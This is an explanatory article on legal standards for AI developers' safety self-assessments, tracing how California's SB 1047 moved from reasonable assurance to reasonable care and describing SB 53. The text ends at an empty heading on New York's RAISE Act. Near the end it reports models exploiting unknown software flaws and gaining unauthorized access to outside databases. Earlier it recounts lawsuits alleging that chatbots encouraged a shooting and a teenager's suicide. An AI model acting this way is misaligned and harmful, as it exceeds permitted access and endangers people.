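# Reasonable assurance and reasonable care as legal standards for AI developers' safety self-assessments

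## Self-assessment, negligence and what the two phrases mean

In the United States, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether a powerful model is safe enough to train, use or release. Reasonable assurance and reasonable care are two legal standards for judging that decision. Reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence, justified by evidence, that a stated result holds, for instance that a model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Reasonable care means acting as carefully as a reasonable person would in the same situation. It is the ordinary test in negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness.

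Suppose a company has trained a new model, tested it for dangerous abilities and added safeguards. Someone senior must now decide whether to release it, because no government agency will make that decision for the company. The company's self-assessment is its own documented judgment that the model is safe enough. If the release goes badly, the company will have to defend that judgment, perhaps years later, to people who know how things turned out.

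Federal policy has so far kept the decision with the companies. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to the most capable ("frontier") models. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, notes that the President expressly ruled out using the framework to require a license or preclearance. Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI" (the FDA approves new drugs), according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as focused on transparency, safety frameworks (developers' written policies for limiting catastrophic risk) and incident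 reporting. Federal policy could change. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care for developers and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A company could contest a block in federal court.

### The elements of negligence

A plaintiff suing for negligence has to establish four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused an injury, and the law recognizes that kind of injury. Lawyers count these elements differently. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, by the law scholar Bryan Choi (2024), gives "four (or five)", since causation divides into two questions. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), combines duty and breach into one element, that the defendant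 "was negligent".

In California, the duty of reasonable care comes from a general statute, *Civil Code section 1714*, which makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause to others by "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or person. The Legislature singled out only one industry there, firearms, to make clear that gun makers are not exempt. An AI developer therefore owes this duty without any special AI statute, just as a driver or a shopkeeper does. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) makes the same point about American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, in general: a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not it has a contract with them.

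The judge, not the jury, decides whether a duty exists. California judges can make exceptions to section 1714 only where public policy clearly supports one, and they weigh factors such as the foreseeability of the harm, the burden on the defendant and the availability of insurance. A defendant generally has no duty to protect people from a third party's conduct unless it has a special relationship with the third party or the victim. This limit could matter a good deal for AI, because much of the concern about powerful models is that third parties would misuse them. OpenAI has denied having such a duty in a Florida federal court, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had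 no duty to warn. A California plaintiff could reply that the defendant put the victim in peril, since the rule that nobody has to rescue a stranger does not cover that case. Van der Merwe and colleagues think states could well reach different results on AI misuse, as they have on gun manufacturers' liability for mass shootings.

A jury normally decides whether a developer breached its duty of care. California's jury instruction, reproduced in Justia's *401. Basic Standard of Care*, defines negligence as doing something that a reasonably careful person would not do in the same situation, or failing to do something that such a person would. The test is objective. Choi explains that an unpaid hobbyist and a paid expert would both have to know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler knows, so ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse. Neither would be expected to adopt cutting-edge research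 that practitioners have yet to establish. In California courts, "ordinary" care means caution in proportion to the apparent danger, so a developer whose own tests point toward weapons capability has to do more than one whose model writes advertising copy. How much more depends partly on what the extra precautions would cost.

To prove causation in California, a plaintiff must show that the defendant's negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, which may be hard when AI is involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. The harm must also typically be bodily injury or property damage. In 2019, in litigation over a gas leak, the California Supreme Court held that the gas company had no duty to guard against purely economic losses, meaning lost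 money that does not result from injury to a person or property. If a cyberattack closed thousands of businesses for a week without damaging anything, they might have the same difficulty recovering their losses.

The plaintiff has to prove all this on the balance of probabilities, or in American usage by a preponderance of the evidence. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI 200 Obligation to Prove More Likely True Than Not True*, jurors who cannot decide whether something is more likely true than not must conclude that the party with the burden did not prove it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, uses nearly the same wording in its model instructions for federal trials.

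Plaintiffs already use these rules against AI companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after heavy use of a roleplaying chatbot, a court let a negligence claim go forward (Fathom, 2025). The plaintiff alleged that the developers knew of the risks and released the product anyway. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three new suits in San Francisco that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. These cases concern harm to individual users, and courts have had little occasion to apply negligence to the mass-casualty risks that frontier AI laws address.

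### Conduct and evidence

Reasonable care is a standard for a developer's conduct, so a developer can meet it and still see its model cause harm. Fathom gives the example of driving at night, which is risky but not necessarily negligent, whereas speeding at night on a winding residential road could well be. Reasonable assurance concerns how well the evidence supports a conclusion, and a developer can work diligently for months without reaching it.

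A hypothetical company wants to know whether its new model would help an untrained person produce a dangerous pathogen. It hires outside biologists to design the test, then gives one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine. The group with the model does slightly better, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and the biologists disagree about whether the test tasks resemble the hard parts of the real work. Everyone did the work carefully, and nobody knows of a better test that the company could have run in the time.

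This company does not have reasonable assurance that the model is safe in this respect, because its evidence is equally consistent with a harmless model and a somewhat dangerous one. Whether it has taken reasonable care is still open, because that depends on its conduct, including releasing the model. A jury might well decide that a prudent developer with that result would have waited, or would have blocked biology questions until it knew more. If the company restricts access, adds filters and watches for misuse, it may have done all that a reasonable person would do, even though it still doesn't know whether the model is dangerous.

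The two standards are closer than they first appear, because reasonable care includes responding sensibly to weak evidence. They differ in how they treat the doubt that remains after sensible precautions. A developer accused of carelessness can reasonably answer that no better test exists yet, but that answer does not supply the missing evidence that reasonable assurance requires.

The two standards also differ in who loses when the evidence is unclear. In a negligence trial the plaintiff carries the burden of proof, so a jury that cannot tell whether the company was careless must find for the company. Under a rule that a developer may release a model only with reasonable assurance of its safety, the same uncertainty counts against release. A regulator enforcing such a rule would presumably still have to prove its case in court, but it would need to show only that the evidence of safety was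 thin, which is easier than showing that the model was dangerous or that anyone had behaved badly. Legislators wrote a test of this kind into an early draft of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, though they later replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), developers had to determine whether they could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability.

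### Where the two standards sit among others

Other standards are available to a legislature or a court. Running from the one that is easiest for a developer to meet to the one that is hardest, a developer falls short:

- under recklessness, if it knew that harm was highly probable and knowingly disregarded the risk;
- under gross negligence, if it took no care at all or departed in an extreme way from what a reasonably careful developer would do;
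- under reasonable care, if it did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done;
- under reasonable assurance, if its evidence does not justify high confidence in the stated result, however hard it worked;
- under strict liability, if its activity caused the harm, however careful it was.

The first two definitions follow the instructions that California judges give to juries. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* (2025) concerns elder abuse, but its central requirement is that the defendant knew of the danger and chose to go on. Gross negligence requires no such awareness. According to the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 425. “Gross Negligence” Explained* (2025), it is a separate claim in California only if a statute makes it one. It therefore mostly matters in statutes that use the phrase to grant partial immunity, for example to a nurse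 who helps at an emergency.

Strict liability applies to a few activities. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), someone who keeps a wild animal is liable for the harm it does no matter how carefully they guard it, and under the Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities* the same rule applies to blasting. Van der Merwe and colleagues think training or releasing a frontier model could conceivably be added to the list, since few firms do it and the risks may be unusually large, but they note that courts hesitate to add activities.

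Reasonable assurance fits a little awkwardly on this ladder. It is above reasonable care because diligence alone does not satisfy it, and below strict liability because a developer with strong evidence of safety has still met it if harm occurs. But the other four standards set a level of fault or require none, while reasonable assurance sets a level of proof. The order of the rungs may also be less meaningful than it looks. Discussing a duty of "utmost care" like the one innkeepers owe to guests, Choi reports that many courts and commentators doubt whether anyone can meaningfully distinguish degrees of care. A jury could have the same trouble telling reasonable assurance from a slightly lower level of confidence.

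### Before harm and after harm

A standard works differently depending on when it is applied. Van der Merwe and colleagues separate three ways for the law to push developers toward safety: rules they must follow in advance, penalties for breaking those rules, and damages after someone is harmed. The first two can operate before anyone is harmed, but damages cannot, because a negligence claim requires an injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody. The police can ticket the driver, but nobody can sue for negligence.

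Pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action over a breach before any harm has happened, therefore usually depends on a statute that creates the power, as the traffic code does. With no outcome to look at, an official using such a power can examine the developer's process and evidence: which tests the staff ran, whether they followed their own safety framework, and whether the results support the conclusion. A careless developer is equally exposed to this kind of review whether or not its carelessness has caused harm. Some powers fall between pre-harm and post-harm enforcement. Under the early draft of SB 1047, the state's Attorney General could seek a full shutdown of a model only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

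After harm occurs, a court knows that the model failed, and often how, and must decide whether a reasonable developer would have guarded against that failure at the time. This is hard to do fairly because people tend to find past events more predictable than they were. Delay makes it harder. Fathom sympathizes with the juror who must decide whether a company chose its tests reasonably ten years earlier, in a young and messy field, and doubts that such a verdict would tell developers much about what care requires by the time it arrived.

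For catastrophic risks, waiting for a lawsuit has a more basic flaw. A company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so, as van der Merwe and colleagues argue, the prospect of a lawsuit gives it no financial reason to prevent harms larger than its entire worth. They would still keep lawsuits, because regulators know less than the companies they oversee and may not update their rules as fast as the technology changes, while a court can judge each case on its facts. Regulation also affects how courts decide these cases. If a developer breaks a safety statute and someone is then hurt in the way the statute was meant to prevent, a court will often treat the breach as strong evidence of negligence. Compliance protects the developer less, since courts typically regard it as necessary but not sufficient unless the legislature has provided otherwise.

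## How California's SB 1047 moved from reasonable assurance to reasonable care

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024, to prevent "critical harm," which the bill defined as mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from listed causes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or harm of comparable gravity. The bill applied only to developers of very large models. The February threshold was 10^26 computing operations in training, about ten times what the largest existing models had probably used, and a later amendment added a minimum cost of $100 million in computing power. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between February and September. In all of them, developers assessed their own models without needing government approval, but what they had to be able to show changed several times.

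### A determination before training

The version of SB 1047 that first went to the California Senate Judiciary Committee required a developer to decide, before it started training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A hazardous capability was the ability to enable one of the catastrophes listed in the bill in a way that would be significantly harder without the model. The developer had to leave a margin for safety and allow for what other people might later do to the model, such as fine-tuning it (training it further on new data) or removing its safeguards. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury to a proposed state office, the Frontier Model Division.

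The determination excused the developer from most of the bill's other duties. A developer without one had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. From the start, the bill required this protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would be enough to prevent critical harm. Wiener's February text defined neither phrase. Excluding a possibility sounds stricter than being assured of something, since an unlikely event is still possible, but the word "reasonably" softens it by an unspecified amount.

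The March 20 version added relief for honest mistakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis for an April 2 hearing, a developer that made a wrong determination in good faith still counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other duties. A developer could not rely on an unreasonable determination, meaning one that overlooked a foreseeable risk or a foreseeable weakness in its testing. A risk was foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a body such as the federal AI Safety Institute, had identified it by the time of release. This was close to a test of reasonable care, five months before those words entered the bill, because a developer's compliance after a wrong determination depended partly on whether it had kept up with what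 others in the field knew.

### The Chamber of Commerce's catch-22

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against the bill. The coalition's best-known argument was that developers had to train a model and test it in a controlled setting to learn whether it was dangerous, yet the bill would not let them train it until they had made that determination. The coalition called this a "perpetual catch-22" that "illogically prevents them from training frontier models altogether". The Chamber's news service, CalChamber (2024), wrote that developers would have "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training".

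The bill originally required a developer to work out whether it could make a positive safety determination. If it could not, it could still train the model under the safeguards just described. Staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee gave this answer to criticism of the bill in April, and they expected most developers to find that they could not make the determination before training. The online *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047* gave a similar answer to another critic, treating the determination as an escape clause from requirements that applied by default. In the April 16 text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the drafters changed "shall" to "may", so that a developer could skip the question, and renamed the positive safety determination a "limited duty exemption".

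The coalition had a better case if it meant that leading developers could hardly ever use the determination. Wiener had defended the computing threshold by arguing that nobody could rule out hazardous capabilities in the next generation of models without testing. By that reasoning, a company at the frontier could not rule them out in a model that did not exist yet. A company some way behind the frontier could more easily use the determination, because it could compare its model with existing ones. Its model qualified if it was no more capable in general, and would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks, than a model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had the exemption.

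The bill did bar some training, though the catch-22 argument did not rest on that bar. A developer without the exemption could not start training a model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. A risk is unreasonable if a reasonable person would not accept it, given its size, its likelihood and the cost of reducing it.

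The bill met little opposition in the Senate. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy lists committee votes of 9 to 0 and 11 to 0 in April. The full Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

Sometime between April 16 and June 5, the drafters changed the exemption's test from requiring a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability to requiring reasonable assurance that the model did not have one and would not come close to having one. The Chamber repeated its catch-22 argument using the new phrase, although the exemption was by then clearly optional.

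The June 5 text also said that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", the only definition of the term the bill ever contained. The line was absent from the April 16 text, survived the June amendments, and disappeared in August along with the term. The definition was a concession to developers, who did not have to be as certain as people usually are when they treat a thing as settled. But it did not specify how much confidence was enough, so a company that was 90 percent sure of its model could not tell from the bill whether it met the standard.

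### June: the exemption goes and the assurance stays

The bill then went to the Assembly. For a hearing on June 18, staff of the privacy committee proposed abolishing the exemption. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives two reasons. It quotes the Chamber's catch-22 as a fair account of developers' "impossible position", which the Senate staff had denied. The second reason is that a bill based on the idea that very large models are inherently risky should not fully exempt some of them. Under the proposal, every developer of a covered model would have to write a protocol and assess the model before using or releasing it.

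This left the assurance test only in the protocol, and the committee changed what the protocol had to assure. The June 5 text required reasonable assurance that the model would lack hazardous capabilities or that the safeguards would be "sufficient to prevent critical harms". The amended text instead required reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". The protocol also had to name specific tests sufficient to provide that assurance.

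Suppose a model could help with a serious cyberattack, and the company's filters catch nearly every attempt to use it that way. The earlier wording required the company to have reasonable assurance that the filters would prevent a catastrophe. The amended wording, which came two months before Wiener dropped the assurance test, required reasonable assurance only that the remaining risk was not unreasonable. That was easier to meet, because the company could argue about how small the risk was and how much it would cost to reduce further.

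The standard was still demanding in one respect, because it also covered altered copies of the model. The same committee staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the computing power used to create it. They compared leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (small units of text) with OpenAI's statement that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. They proposed letting the Frontier Model Division adjust the threshold from 2027, when more evidence might be available.

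The committee made the bill's rule on releasing models stricter. Earlier versions told a developer to "refrain from" releasing a model if an unreasonable risk remained. Staff noted that "refrain" can mean holding back from a passing impulse, according to Merriam-Webster, and worried that a developer might only have to try its best not to release a dangerous model. They replaced the word with a plain prohibition. At the same time, they deleted the bar on starting to train, so by the end of June no provision could stop a developer from training a model.

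The June amendments also addressed a complaint from supporters. In April the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had told senators that "Big Tech companies should not be grading their own homework". The amendments required developers, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a covered model. Developers would still judge the safety of their own models, but the auditor would check how they had done so.

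### Objections to reasonable assurance

A group of Caltech researchers complained in an open letter that the bill required developers to show that no possible use of a model could lead to catastrophe, which they called "virtually impossible". Others put it more strongly, saying developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" this. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) agrees that this would be impossible but points out that the bill did not require it. When the letter appeared, the bill required reasonable assurance and expressly disclaimed full or practical certainty. Brookings thinks the misreading probably helped get the standard removed.

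The researchers still had a point about evidence. Brookings acknowledges that it is hard to bring out everything a frontier model can do, and that good practice for doing so was still developing. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained to lawmakers that the bill would "rely on standards that do not exist", as the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) reports. This was fairly accurate until June, because the bill required developers to implement all "covered guidance", including industry best practices that nobody had yet written down. From June, developers only had to consider applicable guidance. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers and that the science of AI safety was too young for its requirements. She and seven other California Democrats in the House then asked Governor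 Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed.

Immature testing is a stronger objection to reasonable assurance than to reasonable care, because a developer that used the best available tests can answer a charge of carelessness but may still lack reasonable assurance that its model is safe. Supporters of the June text could reply that a company in that position should not release the model. The two sides were not far apart on what tests could show, and disagreed more about who should bear the consequences of the uncertainty. An assurance rule would delay useful products unnecessarily if untestable models are mostly harmless, but it would also hold back dangerous models if some of them are not.

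The Institute for Law & AI criticized the standard as too lenient. In its commentary, it accepted that nobody knows how to build highly reliable frontier systems, and argued that developers should face consequences for a catastrophe whether or not the Attorney General can show that their safety plan failed to "provide reasonable assurance". It worried that a company would focus on writing a plan that would survive a lawsuit instead of making its system safe. Reasonable care is open to the same criticism, since it also lets a developer defend itself by pointing to its plan, and only strict liability would fully address the Institute's objection.

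Investors objected most loudly to the penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, promoted the claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was even more vocal in opposition. Wiener answered both in a letter: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." He added that wrong predictions about a model's performance were not perjury either. He was right about California law, which requires proof that the defendant willfully made a statement they knew to be false. But his answer did not fully resolve the concern. The June text required a senior officer to swear each year that the company complied with the bill, including its requirement for a protocol that provided reasonable assurance. The officer would have been swearing to a judgment on which experts could differ. Brookings reports, without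 endorsing it, some critics' warning that an ambitious prosecutor might exploit this.

In its reply to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz also claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of cost. Brookings counts this as another misrepresentation, because the bill defined a developer by a large amount of computing power. The firm was partly right about cost. The June text set the fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 operations with no dollar minimum, so the rule would have covered companies with smaller budgets as computing became cheaper. Wiener's August amendments added a $10 million minimum.

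Anthropic, the AI developer, took a position between the two camps. In a "Support If Amended" letter on July 23, it told the legislature that the bill's core aims were worthy but that it did not support the bill "in its current form", and it proposed substantial changes. One of them, according to Brookings, was to stop the Attorney General from suing over poor safety practices before any harm had occurred or become imminent.

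### August: reasonable care throughout

Wiener announced a large set of amendments on August 15, which replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained the change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He wrote that developers could not foresee every harm because models can behave in unexpected ways, and that reasonable care is the most common standard in existing tort law. In giving the first reason, Calvin accepted much of what the Caltech researchers had argued, although Wiener's side had never accepted the researchers' account of the bill.

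The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced reasonable assurance with reasonable care in several provisions. The protocol had to specify protections that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The developer had to take reasonable care in testing whether such a risk existed. Before release, it had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that the model's actions could be traced to the model. The bill also listed four considerations for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive.

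The June text would have required the company imagined earlier, whose biology test came out ambiguous, to name tests in its protocol that were sufficient to provide reasonable assurance. An ambiguous result does not provide that assurance, so the Attorney General could have argued that the company was in breach however hard it had worked. Under the final text, the Attorney General would have had to show that a reasonable developer would have tested differently or done more about the result.

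The amendments also addressed the remaining timing problem. The June text still required developers to name their specific tests before training began. Calvin conceded that testing can be iterative and that a developer might not be able to list its tests in advance. The final text required only a testing procedure before training and a record of the specific tests before release.

### Penalties and injunctions

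The same amendments rewrote enforcement. For the safety duties, the changes were these:

| | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | For any violation | Only for a violation that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor; 30% for later violations | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it; 30% for later violations |
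| Injunctions (court orders to act or to stop) | Only after harm or an imminent threat | No such limit in the bill |
| Yearly report to the state | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement of compliance, with no penalty of perjury |

Under the June text, a developer could owe a penalty for a careless protocol that had hurt nobody, but the Attorney General could not get an injunction until there was harm or an imminent threat. Under the final text, the Attorney General could get an injunction before either occurred, but a careless developer owed a penalty only if it had caused harm or an imminent threat. The maximum penalty for a first violation was $10 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing power.

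Courts could still grant injunctions before harm occurred. Calvin described the new rule as closer to ordinary California law, under which a court grants an injunction only against a wrongful act that threatens irreparable injury, and called the bar "high but reachable when truly necessary". The bill also allowed declaratory relief, in which a court rules on what the law requires without ordering anyone to do anything. An Attorney General who learned that a company was about to release a model without assessing it could therefore have gone to court, though it is hard to say whether a judge would have found that a missing assessment threatened irreparable injury.

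Brookings overstates this cut when it says the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. That fits the new limit on penalties, but the final text put no such limit on injunctions. Even for penalties, the harm did not have to be a critical harm, since one injury or one damaged building would have been enough. Brookings is still right that the change removed much of the bill's protective power. An injunction can stop a release that the state knows about, but it does not penalize a company for months of poor testing that nobody outside noticed.

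### The ban on release

The final text kept one provision as a prohibition rather than making it a duty of care. It barred a developer from releasing a model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. Unlike the June version, this ban also covered a company's internal use of its own model. Its risk threshold was narrower, however, since the June version had applied to a model that "can cause or enable" critical harm.

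A developer could perhaps have taken reasonable care and still broken this rule. For example, a company might have tested diligently, found nothing alarming and released a model that turned out to be able to design a pathogen. Read literally, the ban depended on the risk the model posed, whatever the company knew, so the release would have been unlawful. But a court could also have read "unreasonable" as negligence lawyers usually do, by asking what a reasonable developer would have recognized at the time. On that reading, the ban would have added little to the duties of care beyond making clear that customary safeguards alone were not enough for a company that knew of a serious risk. The text supports both readings, and no court ever had to choose between them.

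The choice would have mattered most to developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Brookings, removing the safeguards from leading open models costs less than $2.50 and takes 45 minutes. Brookings thinks a jury could well find that releasing a dangerous model without restriction was a failure of reasonable care. A reader of the online *Guide to SB 1047* feared that the bill would make capable models essentially illegal if users could get around their safeguards, even if the models' value to society was positive. The wording partly eases this concern, since deciding whether a risk is unreasonable normally means weighing it against the burden of avoiding it, including the loss of a valuable model. It helps less where the potential harm is mass casualties, because then even a small probability weighs heavily.

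### What the change of wording did

Brookings judges that the move to reasonable care probably meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". The change in wording supports the first half of that judgment. The new standard also added less to the law, since developers already owed reasonable care without the bill. The final bill mostly added requirements and enforcement around that duty. Developers would have to publish protocols, keep records and undergo yearly outside audits from 2026, and an official could go to court.

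Reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent, as Brookings notes, so courts would have known which question to ask and which side had the burden of proof. But those precedents come from other activities, and they did not establish how many biologists a developer should hire or how much evidence was enough. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had complained in April that the bill used "reasonable" in so many definitions that the word's meaning was becoming hard to determine, and the August text used the word at least as often.

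The effect of the new wording can't be measured separately, because the same amendments also cut the penalties. If Wiener had kept reasonable assurance and adopted the August penalties, a developer with weak evidence of safety would have been in breach but would have owed no penalty until something went wrong. If he had adopted reasonable care and kept the June penalties, the state could have fined careless developers before any harm occurred. Either change alone would have made the bill more lenient, and the change in penalties may well have mattered more to a company's lawyers. Brookings calls the enforcement change the most significant amendment.

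The amendments also dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and limited developers' responsibility to harms their models had "materially" enabled. They tightened the bill, however, by requiring developers to publish their protocols with sensitive details removed.

Companies' reactions do not separate the two effects either. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the amended bill "substantially improved" and wrote that its benefits likely outweighed its costs. Anthropic had asked for a list of changes and got several of them, so its shift since July cannot be attributed to the new standard alone. Many opponents still opposed the bill. In IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, a Mozilla representative argues that the law should address harms from AI as they arise. That objection applies to any duty imposed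 before harm occurs, whatever its standard.

### Passage and veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes the next day. A press report, Ghaffary's (2024) *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing 'severe harm'*, described the bill as requiring companies "to make sure their technology doesn't cause major harm". No version had required that, and the version that passed was the furthest from doing so.

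Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied "stringent standards" even to a large system's basic functions. Neither reasonable care nor reasonable assurance appears in the message. Newsom's complaint was about which models the bill covered, and it would have applied equally to the June text.

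## Which standard applies to developers now

No state law on frontier AI requires a developer releasing a model in December 2026 to have reasonable assurance that the model is safe, and none forbids releasing a dangerous one. Of the three such laws, only California's SB 53 is in force, so the developer's statutory duties come from it. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's main duties start a year later. All three require a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and all three prohibit misleading statements about risk. The ordinary duty of reasonable care also applies, and it is the only one of these obligations that holds the developer to a level of conduct it did not choose.

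### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters, including setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards when a model crosses one, using outside assessors, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and managing the risks of using its models internally.

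The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Foreseeability is a concept from negligence law, but here it only helps determine which risks the framework must cover. The definition does not limit how much of that risk a developer may take.

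Under SB 53, each developer sets its own limit in its safety framework. The company whose biology test came out ambiguous might have a framework that treats a model as dangerous only if volunteers using it do significantly better than volunteers with a search engine. Its result falls short of that threshold, so it can release the model without breaking the law. A rival's framework might call for safeguards whenever testing cannot rule out a real advantage, and the same result would then require the rival to apply them or be in breach. A developer could even write reasonable assurance into its framework, and the Attorney General, who enforces the law through civil penalties, could then hold it to that standard. Companies with stricter frameworks therefore take on more legal exposure, which gives every company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

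A company can also change its framework. After a material modification, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, and the section does not suspend the change in the meantime. A company could lower a threshold, release a model under the new one and explain the change three weeks later. But a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases the model.

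### False and misleading statements

SB 53 comes closest to regulating the quality of an assessment in its rule on statements. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. The rule exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". The statement must meet both conditions, so an honest statement that a careful person would not have made is still a violation. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exception among the bill's late amendments, which also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

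The company with the ambiguous biology test could lawfully report that the test was inconclusive and release the model anyway. If it reported that testing had shown the model was harmless, the Attorney General could call that misleading, and the company would struggle to show that the claim was reasonable. A developer therefore needs evidence to support a confident conclusion, but the rule puts little pressure on a developer that publishes hedged conclusions.

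### The working group and Carnegie's review

SB 53 grew out of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of academics that Newsom convened around the time of the SB 1047 veto. The group published its final report, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on June 17, 2025. Its principles included basing policy on empirical research and making AI developers more transparent, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). The group also recommended third-party assessment, calling transparency and independent risk assessment "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare" (quoted in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). These recommendations address what evidence the public and the state should be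 able to see, but do not specify how safe a model has to be. California's legislators took up the transparency recommendation but did not require audits.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, reviewed SB 53's implementation in November 2026. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. They report that some risks became real in the year after the law passed, when models exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They conclude that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and better information about serious incidents.

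They also leave open which companies such laws should cover and how detailed a framework should be. The level of detail matters most for a developer's self-assessment, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is so vague that a company can hardly break it and a government body has little to check. Singer and colleagues are sympathetic to the law but say it should not be the last word. Three of the report's contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. One went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries, and the other two went to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have to write them.

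### New York's RAISE Act

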